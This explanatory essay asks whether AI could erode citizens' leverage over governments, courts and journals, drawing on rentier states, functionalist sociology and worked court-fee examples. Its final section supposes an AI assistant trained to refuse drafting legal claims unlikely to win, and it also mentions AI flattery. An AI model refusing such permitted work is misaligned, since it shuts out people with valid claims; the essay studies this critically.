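Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them **rentier states**, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that a government which doesn't need its citizens' taxes becomes less responsive to them, because it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army instead.

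*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the comparison more strongly. It states that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent oil money on free health care, schools and public jobs for their citizens. Both fit the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live comfortably but have little say.

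The wider evidence is divided. In 2001, political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons may only reflect differences that existed before the countries found oil. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while its government lived largely on oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one.

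Norway is only a partial test, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Oil states also need human police and officials, so none of them shows what a government would do if it needed hardly anyone. However, many countries will already have working elections and courts when AI arrives, as Norway did when it found oil. The comparison makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't show that an established democracy would fail just because taxpayers lost their leverage.

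The Gulf states are a second, less familiar test. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have no vote and little influence. Employers need foreign workers in general but can easily replace any one of them. This suggests that AI could weaken people's position by making each worker easier to replace, long before it made human work unnecessary.

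### Votes and rights without economic leverage

Pensioners are the clearest evidence that people can keep political influence without being needed. They no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. But other people also help protect their position, since most workers expect to grow old, and human officials and judges make sure election results take effect.

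Legal rights may outlast the power behind them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite its strong starting position and extensive property. Voters could lose power in a similar way if they still elected a parliament but its members approved laws that AI systems had drafted and no human understood. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as formal authority that persists after effective influence has gone.

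It also separates having little influence now from losing it permanently, which would mean there was no realistic way to restore it. A parliament that had handed its drafting to AI could in principle hire human lawyers again. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments might use AI surveillance to stop the protests that would force such a reversal. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, because authoritarian governments suppress open dissent, they have little data from which a system could learn to predict it. A government might still stop protests with cruder methods, but the case that the loss would be permanent is weaker than the case that people would lose leverage.

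### Whether slow change protects people

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by human and organizational change. AI may design a new drug quickly, for example, but testing it on patients still takes years. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

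Slow change would help, because a country that took forty years to automate its offices could notice its government becoming less responsive and design another way to keep it responsive. Yet some of the obstacles that slow AI down, such as licensing rules and professional norms, also keep people necessary. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove obstacles that block useful progress, so their reforms could weaken some of the protection that slow change provides.

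Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI continuing to improve, but not on it transforming society quickly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. So far the assumption has held up well. Williams cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Kapoor and colleagues reply that tasks with easily checked answers give a misleading picture. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

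Williams sympathizes with such scepticism but thinks it has limits. Williams argues that the best arguments of sceptics in general, Narayanan included, concern how fast and how far AI will change the world, not the direction of the change. This point is especially relevant here because Kulveit and colleagues predict a slow loss of leverage. To refute them, a sceptic would have to show that institutions will keep needing large numbers of people.

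Narayanan comes closest to doing this in a separate note. He argues that AI will take over any task people can specify clearly, while people keep the essential, hard-to-describe work between those tasks. Narayanan thinks this bottleneck keeps humans in control, although AI research that ran entirely without people could remove it. But if an insurer replaces 980 of its 1,000 employees with AI and keeps twenty to handle what the software can't, those twenty may control the software very well and could still halt the company by striking, while the other 980 have lost that power.

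Even the remaining twenty might not use their own judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If teams are most efficient when their human members let the AI shape their values and decisions, other people will lose work to those teams. An insurer could then employ a person at every important step and still decide claims much as it would without them.

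## Can claims about institutional functions be tested?

Much of the case that aligned AI can damage institutions rests on claims about the functions that existing practices serve, such as that the effort of writing a letter limits how many letters an agency receives, or that taxation gives citizens leverage over their government. Such claims are easy to make up, because almost any practice has some useful effect that an observer could call its function.

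Social scientists have explained practices by their functions since the nineteenth century, as when Marx held that the state served the interests of the ruling class. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* reports that social scientists have found such explanations irresistible, while critics have found them mysterious. Two of the most influential critics are the philosopher of science Carl Hempel and the political theorist Jon Elster.

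### What Hempel's schema establishes

In a 1959 essay, Hempel asked whether a thing's function can explain why the thing is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out the reasoning that Hempel examined. Here *s* is a system, such as an animal or an agency, *i* is one of its traits, and *n* is a condition it needs:

1. At a certain time, *s* functions adequately in its setting.
2. It functions adequately in that setting only if *n* holds.
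3. If *s* had trait *i*, then *n* would hold as a result.
4. Therefore *s* has trait *i*.

In the stove consultation, the argument would run as follows. The agency makes workable rules, which it can do only if its staff find the important comments. If letters take effort to write, few enough arrive for the staff to find the important ones. Therefore letters take effort to write.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the staff might be finding the important comments with software. Similarly, an artificial pump can circulate an animal's blood without a heart. The argument becomes valid if step 3 says that *n* holds only if *s* has trait *i*, but then step 3 is usually false. Hempel's schema therefore establishes at most that the trait or one of its functional alternatives meets the need. Functional analysis can still guide research, and *What Functions Explain* (2000) calls it uncontroversial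 as a way of deciding where to look for causes.

People who predict that AI will damage an institution argue in the opposite direction, from the loss of a trait to the failure of the system. Their argument has the same gap, so they must show that none of Merton's functional alternatives will take over in time. Whether one will depends on facts about budgets, software and law.

The phrase "functions adequately" is also a problem. Cummins argues that being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions, which makes the definition circular. For an animal, "alive and healthy" could replace the phrase, although some salmon die from reproducing while their sex organs work perfectly. A court has no obvious equivalent of health. If someone defines a working court as one where filing is hard enough to keep the queue short, easier filing damages the court by definition and no evidence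 could show otherwise. A usable measure must not mention the trait being tested, which here is the difficulty of filing. One candidate is how often a second judge, given the same file, reaches the same decision.

### Elster's feedback loop

Elster accepted functional explanations only under strict conditions. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, quote the five that he set out in 1983. A function F explains an institution or pattern of behaviour X in a group Z only if:

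1. F is an effect of X.
2. F benefits Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend F.
4. The members of Z do not recognize F, or at least do not recognize that X causes it.
5. F maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Suppose some bakers leave their dough overnight because their parents did. This makes the bread keep longer, though none of the bakers knows that this is the reason. The longer-lasting bread attracts more customers, so the bakeries open branches, and the new staff learn the habit. All five conditions hold, and the longer-lasting bread helps explain why the habit survives.

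Most functional explanations fail the fifth condition because writers assume the loop without showing it. Elster's essay in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) gives an example, from the historian Paul Veyne, of a benefit that does not explain the behavior that produces it. Subjects in the ancient world resigned themselves to their rulers, which benefited the rulers. But severe inequality both caused the resignation and made it useful, so the usefulness did not cause the resignation. Elster also complained that writers can choose any time span that suits their argument. If a law hurts factory owners this year, a writer can always claim that it will help them in ten years.

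Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think Elster was wrong to include the third and fourth conditions. Someone notices almost every effect, and a benefit that nobody intends or recognizes is especially hard to disprove. The history of arXiv supports their view. Its staff now say that slow writing used to protect the moderators, and it did so whether or not anyone recognized it.

### Three defences of functional explanation

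G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, argued that we can know that a function explains something before we know how it does so. Suppose that factories grow in exactly those industries where larger factories have lower costs. We can then reasonably conclude that they grow because size cuts costs, without knowing whether managers planned it or the firms that happened to expand drove the others out of business. In Cohen's account, such an explanation rests on a **consequence law**, a regularity of the form "whenever X would have this effect, X occurs".

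Cohen did not think a society's need for an institution is enough to explain why it has one. In another essay in Roemer's collection, he imagines ten communities that will each fall apart without a religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, because its people like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needs a religion, but that need is not why it has one.

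Elster conceded that consequence laws were hard to fault in principle, but objected that there are often too few cases to establish one. The rise of capitalism, for instance, seems to have happened only once. The largest claims about AI have the same problem, since no society has yet replaced most of its workers with machines.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe answered the critics in 1968 by defining a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of an arrangement are among its essential causes. His diagram has three parts: a variable that stays fairly steady, a pressure that disturbs it, and an activity that restores it. In a heated house, cold weather lowers the temperature, and the thermostat turns on the furnace, which raises the temperature again. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004) quotes Stinchcombe's conclusion that functional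 explanations "can be tested against the facts" like any other causal theory.

The management journal *Organization Science*, which recruited more editors as submissions rose, could be such a system. The extra manuscripts are the pressure, careful review is the variable, and recruitment is the activity. If recruitment functions to protect careful review, then recruitment should speed up when reviews get worse and slow down when they recover.

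A feedback loop that works well can hide the effect a researcher is looking for. If a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter, the cold weather shows up in the fuel bill but not in the indoor temperature record. Similarly, the American federal courts may be keeping a steady pace through longer hours or less careful reading, so researchers also need to measure judges' hours and the quality of their decisions.

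In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, Kincaid (1990) observed that neither social scientists nor philosophers had agreed on when functional explanations are legitimate. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, Kincaid divides such an explanation into the claim that a practice has a certain effect and the claim that it exists to promote that effect. Comparing settings can provide evidence for the second claim. If filing fees persist because they keep caseloads manageable, busy courts should be more likely to keep them than courts with time to spare.

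The second claim is still harder to test than the first. One can test whether fees deter people by changing the fee and counting the lawsuits, but testing whether fees exist because they deter people requires working out what would happen to the fee if it stopped deterring anyone. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* argues that this is a special difficulty and that knowing the mechanism can resolve it. For a filing fee, the minutes of a meeting might show the mechanism, if they record that officials kept the fee to hold down the caseload.

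### Why it exists and what it does

Cummins thought that Hempel and others were wrong to use a thing's function to explain why it is there. Suppose a stone falls from a ruined building, lodges upright in a mosaic, and casts a shadow that local people use for centuries to tell the time. The stone's function is now to tell the time, but that doesn't explain how it got there.

Friction in the stove consultation is like the fallen stone. A letter used to take an evening because writing is hard, and it would have taken an evening even if no agency had needed protection. The friction therefore did not exist because it protected officials, though it may still have protected them.

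"X exists because it does Y" is a claim about X's origin or persistence, and it needs something like Elster's loop or Cohen's law to support it. "X does Y, and Y would suffer without it" is a claim about X's causal role. In the Wisconsin notes, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright illustrates the difference with breakfast. The statement that children do better at school if they eat breakfast describes an effect of breakfast. It would explain why they eat breakfast only if doing well at school somehow made them keep eating it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that Durkheim made the same distinction in 1895, when he insisted that sociologists investigate the cause of a social fact separately from its function.

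Cummins defines a function as a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system. An assembly line can produce cars because each worker does a certain task, and that task is the worker's function on the line. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that such an account can fail in two ways. First, the system may not have the capacity. Japanese consultations may be an example, if officials really do settle policy before the public comments arrive. Second, the account may misdescribe how the parts produce the capacity. If the stove agency had always learned about faulty test methods from telephone calls, limiting the number of letters would have contributed little to finding them.

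The argument about AI mostly relies on claims about causal role: effort used to limit how many letters people sent and show which applicants were able, independent reviewers catch one another's oversights, and AI can weaken these effects. These claims do not depend on how the arrangements arose, so objections to functional explanations of origin do not apply to them. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* replies to Cummins that causal history can still matter to a thing's function. History also affects who will repair the damage. Officials who set a filing fee can raise it, but nobody set the effort of writing a letter, so it may be nobody's job to replace it.

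Hempel's two points still apply to claims about causal role, though in a changed form. Anyone making such a claim needs an independent measure of how well the institution works and must rule out functional alternatives. Cummins notes that the function of the left kidney is to clean the blood, yet the blood normally stays clean without it because the right kidney does the same job. So even good evidence that X does Y does not show that Y would be done less well without X. Elster's demand for a feedback loop now applies only to claims about thresholds and collapse.

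### When a claim needs a loop

Someone who predicts that AI will lengthen the wait for a judgment from three days to thirty has to assume only more cases and the same number of judges, without any feedback loop. Predicting that courts will collapse takes more evidence, because long waits discourage people from suing and pressure legislators to appoint more judges, and both reactions shorten the queue. Anyone who predicts collapse has to show that these reactions will fail, or that a stronger feedback loop will lengthen the queue.

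Suppose that AI assistants send a benefits office 1,000 extra claims, and that some applicants who hear nothing file again. If every 100 extra filings lead to 30 repeat filings, the original 1,000 produce 300 more, those produce 90, and so on. The total is

total extra filings = first increase / (1 − g)

where *g* is the number of further filings that each extra filing causes. With *g* at 0.3, the office gets about 1,430 extra filings. At 0.9 it gets 10,000, and at 1 or above the number grows without limit until something else changes. A claim about collapse therefore has to identify the loop and offer evidence that *g* is at least 1.

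The argument for gradual disempowerment relies on feedback loops. For example, automation reduces citizens' leverage, and governments that depend less on citizens may then automate more. If each step of automation led to a further step half its size, the total would level off at twice the first step, which could still be serious. Kulveit and colleagues describe several such loops, and testing their argument would require estimating how strong they are.

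### A test in five parts

Researchers can test a claim that AI damages an institution if they specify five things before looking at the results. They need to name one function, so that they can't switch to another if the first is unharmed. They also need a variable that measures how well the institution performs that function, and a level at which they will say it has failed. Finally, they need a comparison group to help exclude other causes, such as the inequality in Veyne's example, and a time limit, so that they don't wait indefinitely for the result they expect.

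The table applies these requirements to one claim from each field. The failure levels are illustrative, and other researchers could reasonably choose different ones.

| | Courts | Freelance markets | Journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI-assisted filings make judges overlook more | AI-written proposals lead employers to hire weaker workers | Reviewers who share an AI assistant miss the same errors |
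| Named function | Judges notice the facts that decide a case | Effort spent on proposals helps employers identify able workers | Each reviewer catches errors that the others miss |
| Measured variable | Share of closed cases that a second judge would decide differently | Share of hired freelancers who pass a standard skills test | Share of planted errors that all three reviewers miss |
| Failure level | A rise of 5 percentage points | A fall of 5 percentage points | Twice the share in the comparison group |
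| Comparison group | Courts where filings have grown little | Kinds of job for which the site does not offer the AI tool | Papers that editors randomly assign to reviewers without AI |
| Time horizon | Three years | One year | One round of reviews |
| Refuted if | Disagreement rises no more in the busy courts than in the others | Hired freelancers remain as able as in the comparison jobs | Panels with AI miss no more errors than panels without it |

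For the courts, comparing different kinds of case before the same judge would be a mistake, because a judge who spends more time on civil rights complaints has less time for patents, and both may suffer. If second judges would have disagreed with 10% of decisions before AI, researchers would need about 1,250 cases from the busy courts and 1,250 from the quieter ones in each period, before and after the increase in filings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in disagreement. Other judges would have to decide all 5,000 cases again. If a study of 200 cases found no change, that would be only weak evidence against the claim.

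In the freelance market, the claim could be false even if employers stopped reading proposals. If they hired equally able people by looking at past work, the market would still perform its function without that signal. The steady completion rates on Freelancer.com are early evidence against the claim. The claim that able newcomers are harmed is separate and would need its own test.

The journal claim is the easiest to test because editors can assign reviewers at random. They would plant errors in manuscripts with the authors' permission. Retracted papers would be a poor substitute, since a model may have learned about the retraction in training. Reviewers who share an AI assistant could well catch more errors than independent reviewers. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers let through 2.7% of flaws, so a panel sharing an assistant that missed only 2% would let fewer through.

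Such a test would not show whether better AI could have prevented the damage. In the courts, researchers could set aside filings with invented citations or irrelevant arguments and measure how much of judges' time the remaining filings took. In the journal experiment, experts could remove every false statement from the AI reports given to some review panels. If those panels still missed more errors than panels without AI, false statements could not have caused the harm. The cause might instead be what the reports left out, or reviewers looking less hard for errors themselves.

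### Trends, staggered introductions and simulations

A before-and-after trend is often the easiest evidence to get, and it can cover a whole institution. The figures on American lawsuits, for example, cover millions of federal cases. But a trend has no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the time could have caused it. The evidence is stronger when a rival explanation predicts something different, as the explanation based on rising debt did for the lawsuits.

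Evidence about causes is usually better when a tool reaches different groups at different times. Suppose a company launches a filing assistant in one county in January and in a similar county in July. By June, monthly filings have risen from 100 to 130 in the first county and from 100 to 110 in the second. The smaller rise in the second county suggests that 10 of the first county's 30 extra filings would have come anyway and that the assistant caused the other 20. If filings in the second county then rise by about 20 after July, a different cause could explain both increases only if it followed the same schedule as the launches.

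This works only if the tool doesn't affect people who haven't received it yet. On Freelancer.com, employers also began to give less weight to tailoring in proposals written without the tool, so comparing proposals written with and without it would miss any loss of trust that the tool caused in both. Launch dates also aren't always accidental. Petrol stations choose when to buy pricing software, and some may buy it when they already expect higher margins. Slow damage, such as a shortage of experienced lawyers ten years later, is also hard to detect with staggered introductions because every group has the tool by then.

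Researchers can make every AI output accurate and rerun the same history in a simulation, but not in a real court. Simulations are well suited to studying feedback loops and failures that can occur whether or not AI is aligned. But their results depend on what researchers build into them. For example, Galdin and Silbert's simulated job market could not show employers adapting to the loss of the signal. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs show that software can learn to keep prices high without communicating, but they don't show that this happens at any particular shop.

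A simulation is more convincing when its most important numbers come from real institutions. For the benefits office, researchers could use a staggered rollout of an AI assistant to estimate how many claims it adds, and office records to estimate how many people file again after a long wait. If *g* turned out to be about 0.3, repeat filings alone would not cause a collapse, however fast claims were rising.

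## Does the argument favour existing institutions?

Someone can show that an institution serves a function and still be defending an injustice. If researchers confirmed that the expense of suing keeps courts from falling behind, people who profit when others can't afford to sue could cite that finding as a reason to change nothing. In the 1950s and 1960s, critics accused functionalist sociologists of supplying such reasons. Their criticism is also relevant to the argument that AI damages institutions, because much of that argument treats old obstacles to writing, filing and applying as useful.

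### The charge of conservatism

In *Out of Utopia*, Dahrendorf (1958) compared Parsons's social system to the imaginary societies of Plato, Huxley and Orwell. The members of these imaginary societies agree on values and have nothing to fight over. Children grow up, learn their roles and replace their parents, and the society stays as it was. Such a society could not produce a rebel, so an author who wants one has to introduce one by chance. Dahrendorf thought Parsons treated conflict in much the same way, blaming it on disturbed individuals or something outside the system.

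Dahrendorf objected to a "conservatism of complacency", in which sociologists study how a society keeps running, stop worrying about its faults and so end up on the side of whoever is in charge. He did not accuse Parsons of having conservative politics. He proposed starting from the opposite assumption, that coercion holds societies together and conflict is normal, so its absence needs explaining. But he conceded that sociologists need both models, because some problems make sense only in terms of stability.

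AI is easy to describe in the way Dahrendorf objected to, as an outside force that upsets a stable system. In such a description, a court runs smoothly until chatbots bring a wave of lawsuits. Dahrendorf would also have wanted an explanation of why there were so few lawsuits before. Perhaps few tenants sued their landlords because they had few complaints, or perhaps they couldn't afford to.

In *The Sociological Imagination*, first published in 1959, Mills (2000) mocks Parsons by translating whole pages of his prose into a few plain sentences. Mills's main complaint is that Parsons left out power. In an army, a factory or a family, some people's expectations count for more than others', so Mills defines an institution as "a set of roles graded in authority". Order doesn't prove agreement, since galley slaves can row in time without sharing any of their master's values. Mills concludes that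 theories like Parsons's tend to justify stable domination. He thought their obscurity limited their public appeal but could also make them more useful as ideology. Parsons has a partial defence, because he called a fully integrated society a limiting case, like a frictionless machine, and did not claim that one existed. This answers the complaint that he assumed harmony better than the complaint that he left out power.

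By the late 1960s, many people saw any concern with social order as a thinly disguised defence of the status quo, according to *Theories of Social Order*. Alvin Gouldner developed this suspicion in *The Coming Crisis of Western Sociology* (1970). His 1964 survey had found about 80% of American sociologists favourable to functionalism, as Steinmetz and Chae report in *Sociology in an Era of Fragmentation*. Gouldner argued that people who defend "order" are defending one order, with its own distribution of money and opportunity. In his view, they present the choice as order or chaos, when their opponents want a different order. He added that disorder grows when an old arrangement is failing and its defenders refuse to replace it.

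Gouldner explained theories largely by the feelings and social position of the people who held them. This approach can show why comfortable professors liked functionalism, but a theory may be convenient for its supporters and still be true.

### A function claimed for inequality

In 1945 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore argued that every society needs unequal rewards, which made them an ideal target for the critics. Tumin (1953), in *Some Principles of Stratification*, sets out their reasoning. Some positions matter more than others and require special skills. Few people have the talent to learn those skills, and training demands sacrifices. The positions must therefore offer more money and prestige, or talented people won't train for them. Davis and Moore concluded that inequality is both useful and inevitable.

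Tumin disputed nearly every step. He argued that a factory can't run without its labourers any more than it can without its engineers. If engineers are harder to replace, that is partly because the existing system of rewards gave them bargaining power. The sacrifices of training are smaller than they look, because parents usually pay for it, often with the high incomes from their own privileged positions. Tumin estimated that graduates make up their lost earnings within about ten years, yet their higher pay continues for decades afterwards. The public could also pay for training, and some people would do skilled work out of enjoyment or a sense of duty.

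Tumin's most damaging objection is that inequality can undermine the function Davis and Moore claimed for it. Where education depends on parents' wealth, many talented children never find out what they could have done. Elites also tend to restrict entry to their own positions, and Tumin gives American doctors as an example. A society can then end up with fewer skilled people than its talent would allow.

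A claim like Davis and Moore's can still be tested. Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out in 1963 that generals matter more in war than in peace, so if the theory is right, their rewards should rise when a war begins. That would suggest that rewards follow importance, but it wouldn't show that a general's children deserve better schools than a private's.

The case for keeping lawsuits expensive resembles Davis and Moore's argument. Judges' time is scarce, some disputes deserve more of it than others, and the cost of suing reserves it for people with enough at stake to pay. Tumin's objection also applies. If the cost keeps out poor people with good claims, judges waste their time on less deserving cases.

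### Can stability be a standard at all?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas and Luhmann debated a more basic problem in their joint 1971 book. Habermas pointed out that a biologist can tell when an animal has died, but nobody can say in the same way when a society has. Whether France survived its revolution, for example, depends on what one thinks France was. The standard for judging a society therefore has to come from its members, and Habermas looked for it in what they could agree on in a free discussion decided only by the better argument. He feared that a theory concerned only with keeping systems running would help administrators manage people who had never agreed to the arrangements.

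Luhmann denied that he was defending existing structures. He started from a problem, such as how to settle disputes with binding decisions, and compared the arrangements that could solve it. Such a comparison might well show that the present arrangement is a poor one. He also replied that a discussion is itself a social system with limited capacity. Only one person can speak at a time, so most matters never come up, and a court could not hear cases if it first needed everyone's reasoned agreement to its procedures.

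Luhmann argued in a 1969 book on legal procedure that courts get people to accept decisions they disagree with. Someone who loses after taking part in a hearing that looked fair finds it hard to rally others against the result. But a court could be stable in this sense even if half the people with valid claims never got a hearing, as long as they stayed quiet. Habermas is right that stability alone can't justify such a court. Luhmann's reply is more convincing on practical questions, since no amount of discussion will let a judge hear twice as many cases.

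### Merton's reply and what later functionalists conceded

Merton thought functional analysis was neither inherently conservative nor inherently radical, and noted that critics had called it both. According to Elwell's *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, he blamed its conservative reputation on unnecessary assumptions made by some functionalists, chiefly anthropologists. Researchers can drop those assumptions and ask which groups a practice helps, which it harms and what else could serve the same function. Merton also advised them to look at how other societies handle the same problem. For example, comparing American marriages, which are mostly for love, with marriages arranged by parents can show who gains and who loses under each system.

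Merton's best example is the political machine, a party organization that ran an American city through favours and bribery. Machines kept returning to power after reformers threw them out because, Merton argued, the local bosses also found jobs, food and assistance for poor immigrants without asking many questions. He quotes a Boston boss who said that people needed someone to give them "none of your law and your justice, but help". He concluded that reformers would keep failing until they provided this help in some other way, which was not a defence of corruption.

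Conservatives have long valued the idea that institutions have useful effects nobody planned, as Muller notes in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. But Gouldner himself had once used Merton's concepts to criticize authority. His early study of a gypsum company used the concept of latent functions to expose the domination behind workplace rules, and that of functional alternatives to suggest other ways of running a factory, according to Burawoy in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*.

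The method is therefore not inherently conservative. But Merton also wanted researchers to work out the net balance of an institution's effects, and Tumin doubted that anyone could add up long-term and short-term consequences without relying on personal values. Two researchers might agree on every effect of a filing fee and still disagree about whether it does more good than harm.

In the 1980s the American sociologist Jeffrey Alexander revived Parsons's tradition under the name **neofunctionalism** and conceded much of what the critics had said. He made room for conflict, rejected Parsons's optimism about modern society and wanted to move functionalism to the left. He kept equilibrium only as a reference point for the analyst, much as an economist can measure a deficit against a balanced budget without thinking that every deficit is bad. Using equilibrium this way removes most of the conservatism,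 and also means that upsetting an equilibrium is no longer a harm in itself. Anyone who says that AI damages courts by lengthening the queue has to explain why the shorter queue was better and for whom.

### Is the cost of going to court worth keeping?

Suppose 1,000 tenants in a city each have a $900 dispute with a landlord. 400 have strong claims, which win 90% of the time, and 600 have weak claims, which win 10% of the time. Suing costs $200, mostly for help with the paperwork, and half the tenants in each group can't afford it. A strong claim is worth $810 on average, so every tenant who has one and can afford to sue will do so. A weak claim is worth only $90, so nobody pays $200 to bring one.

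The cost of suing screens out weak claims, which helps the court, but it also keeps out 200 tenants with strong ones. Then an AI assistant reduces the cost to $20. An honest assistant would tell the 600 tenants with weak claims that they will probably lose, but suing would still be worth $20 to them.

| Arrangement | Strong claims filed | Weak claims filed | Strong claims shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
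| Suing costs $200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| AI reduces the cost to $20 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| AI, and the court adds a $200 fee | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| AI, and the court charges losers $200 | 400 | 0 to 300 | 0 |

A charge for losing deters weak claims without requiring payment in advance. It works less well on the 300 tenants who have weak claims and no money, because the court can't collect from them. It may also deter some cautious tenants with strong claims.

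Real fees may screen even less well. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking a case to an employment tribunal, partly to discourage weak claims. Claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise. Many good claims were worth too little to justify the fee. The UK Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017, after the trade union Unison challenged them. It reasoned that courts also benefit people who never use them, since employers are more likely to obey the law when they know workers can sue. Claims then rose again, and the backlog grew.

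Landlords gain most from the old arrangement. The 200 tenants who can't afford to sue would have recovered about $162,000 between them, and landlords who realize this have a reason to keep more deposits. The court's statistics would show a short queue and hardly any weak claims, but none of these losses.

The model of uncorrected errors has the same omission, because it counts wrong judgments but not sound claims that never reached a judge. In its example, AI helped 375 more people a month to bring sound claims, and the court began to leave 10 wrong judgments a month uncorrected. If sound claims that are never heard also count as errors, the court used to leave 375 errors a month uncorrected and now leaves 10. On that count, AI mostly exposed an existing injustice, since the court had kept up with its work only because those people did not bring their claims.

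The result could change if overload made judges careless, but they would have to get about 35% of cases wrong, instead of 8%, to cancel the gain. However, a wrong judgment may do far more harm than an unheard claim. A family can lose its home through a wrong judgment, while many unheard claims concern small overcharges. If one wrong judgment counts as much as ten unheard claims, an error rate of only 10% would cancel the gain.

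Overload also hurts one side more than the other. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that it usually protects whoever already has the money. The landlord keeps the $900 while the tenant waits, so a cheap lawsuit that takes three years may be little better for her than one she can't afford. People with urgent cases, such as someone seeking protection from a violent partner, may suffer most, and they would benefit if the court restored its barriers. So would landlords and others who are often sued.

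Friction also protected some poor people from being sued. When a lawsuit was expensive, a company had little reason to pursue a $150 debt, but AI can make such suits profitable. If debt collectors file many of the new cases, as Georgetown Law's evidence suggests they might, cheaper filing will burden some of the same people it helps to bring their own suits.

### Protecting the function instead of the arrangement

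These arguments suggest that reformers should protect the function an arrangement serves, and keep the arrangement itself only if nothing fairer would serve that function equally well. They also suggest that reformers should identify who gains and loses from the arrangement, compare it with feasible alternatives, and count the harm people would suffer during the change.

The courts' function is to hear sound claims carefully and within a reasonable time. A high cost of suing serves this function poorly, and in the tenants' case a charge for losing would serve it better. But if the court needs two years to introduce that charge, delays could ruin people in the meantime. A temporary limit on filings might then be justified, especially if it had a fixed end date and exempted urgent cases and people without money.

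The rule gives different results for other kinds of friction. Petrol stations' slow reactions to each other's prices made undercutting worthwhile, which benefited customers and shut nobody out, so there is little unfairness in trying to preserve the effect. Polished English helped editors choose between papers but put authors who write in a second language at a disadvantage, which is a good reason to look for a replacement. The effort of writing to an agency lies in between, because it kept submissions few enough to read but favoured people with time and schooling.

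The rule is hard to follow when nobody knows what an arrangement does until it is gone. That is a reason to change things slowly. But slow change also benefits those who profit from the old arrangement, and they can always say that it might have some undiscovered use.

Sometimes the rule gives no answer. Suppose all 1,000 tenants sue, the court can hear only 400 of them, and the city won't pay for more judges or allow a charge for losing. The court could choose cases by lottery, which would give every tenant the same chance of a hearing. It would then hear about 160 strong claims and 240 weak ones, whereas the old $200 cost let through 200 strong claims and no weak ones. The lottery would help fewer wronged tenants, but about 80 of those it helped could never have paid the $200. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much equal access matters compared with the number of wrongs put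 right, and we can't decide that by analysing the court's functions.

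## Changing the models or changing the rules around them

There are alternatives to drawing lots in the city whose court can hear only 400 of its 1,000 tenants. The companies behind the tenants' AI assistants could train them to discourage weak claims. The court could make filing harder again, or use AI to decide more cases. Before the claims arrived, it could also have tested how many it could handle. Governments and developers are already trying some of these responses, mostly on a small scale.

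### Training assistants to hold back

Suppose that four-fifths of the tenants use the same assistant, and its developer trains it not to draft claims that will probably fail. It refuses 480 of the 600 tenants with weak claims, and filings fall from 1,000 to 520, still more than the court can hear. Weak claims win one time in ten, so 48 of those 480 tenants would have won if they had sued. If half of the 480 switch to an assistant without such a rule, filings rise to 760.

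As with software flaws, a developer can notice a surge that no single user sees. But to count the claims against landlords that its users are drafting this month, it has to analyse what they tell their assistants about their legal troubles. It also doesn't know how many judges are available unless the court tells it.

An assistant could tell its user frankly that the claim is poor instead of refusing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest training models in simulated groups where flattery leads to worse results for everyone than honest disagreement. That might teach a model when to push back. They also cite evidence that advanced models often fail to cooperate in such settings, so the training would have to overcome an existing tendency.

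Even if the training worked, somebody would have to decide how many lawsuits are too many. A developer that tells its assistant to refuse claims with less than a 30% chance of success, rather than less than 10%, changes who gets to sue. Legislatures and judges normally set such limits in public, and people can challenge their decisions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raise a similar worry about governments that buy AI models. They compare these models with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows that somebody is putting pressure on it. But a developer's values are part of a model's default settings, and officials may not notice them or know how to change them. Similarly, one of the tenants who gets a discouraging answer can't easily tell whether it reflects the law or a company's policy. Many tenants may also come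 to believe that small claims are never worth bringing. Großmann calls this effect performative target shift, meaning that AI systems change the values by which people later judge them.

The public, rather than developers, could write the principles that models follow. In experiments that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, representative groups of citizens drafted such principles. The resulting models did about as well on safety measures as models with developers' principles, and showed less bias. Different countries would probably want different rules about lawsuits, so one set of principles would not be enough.

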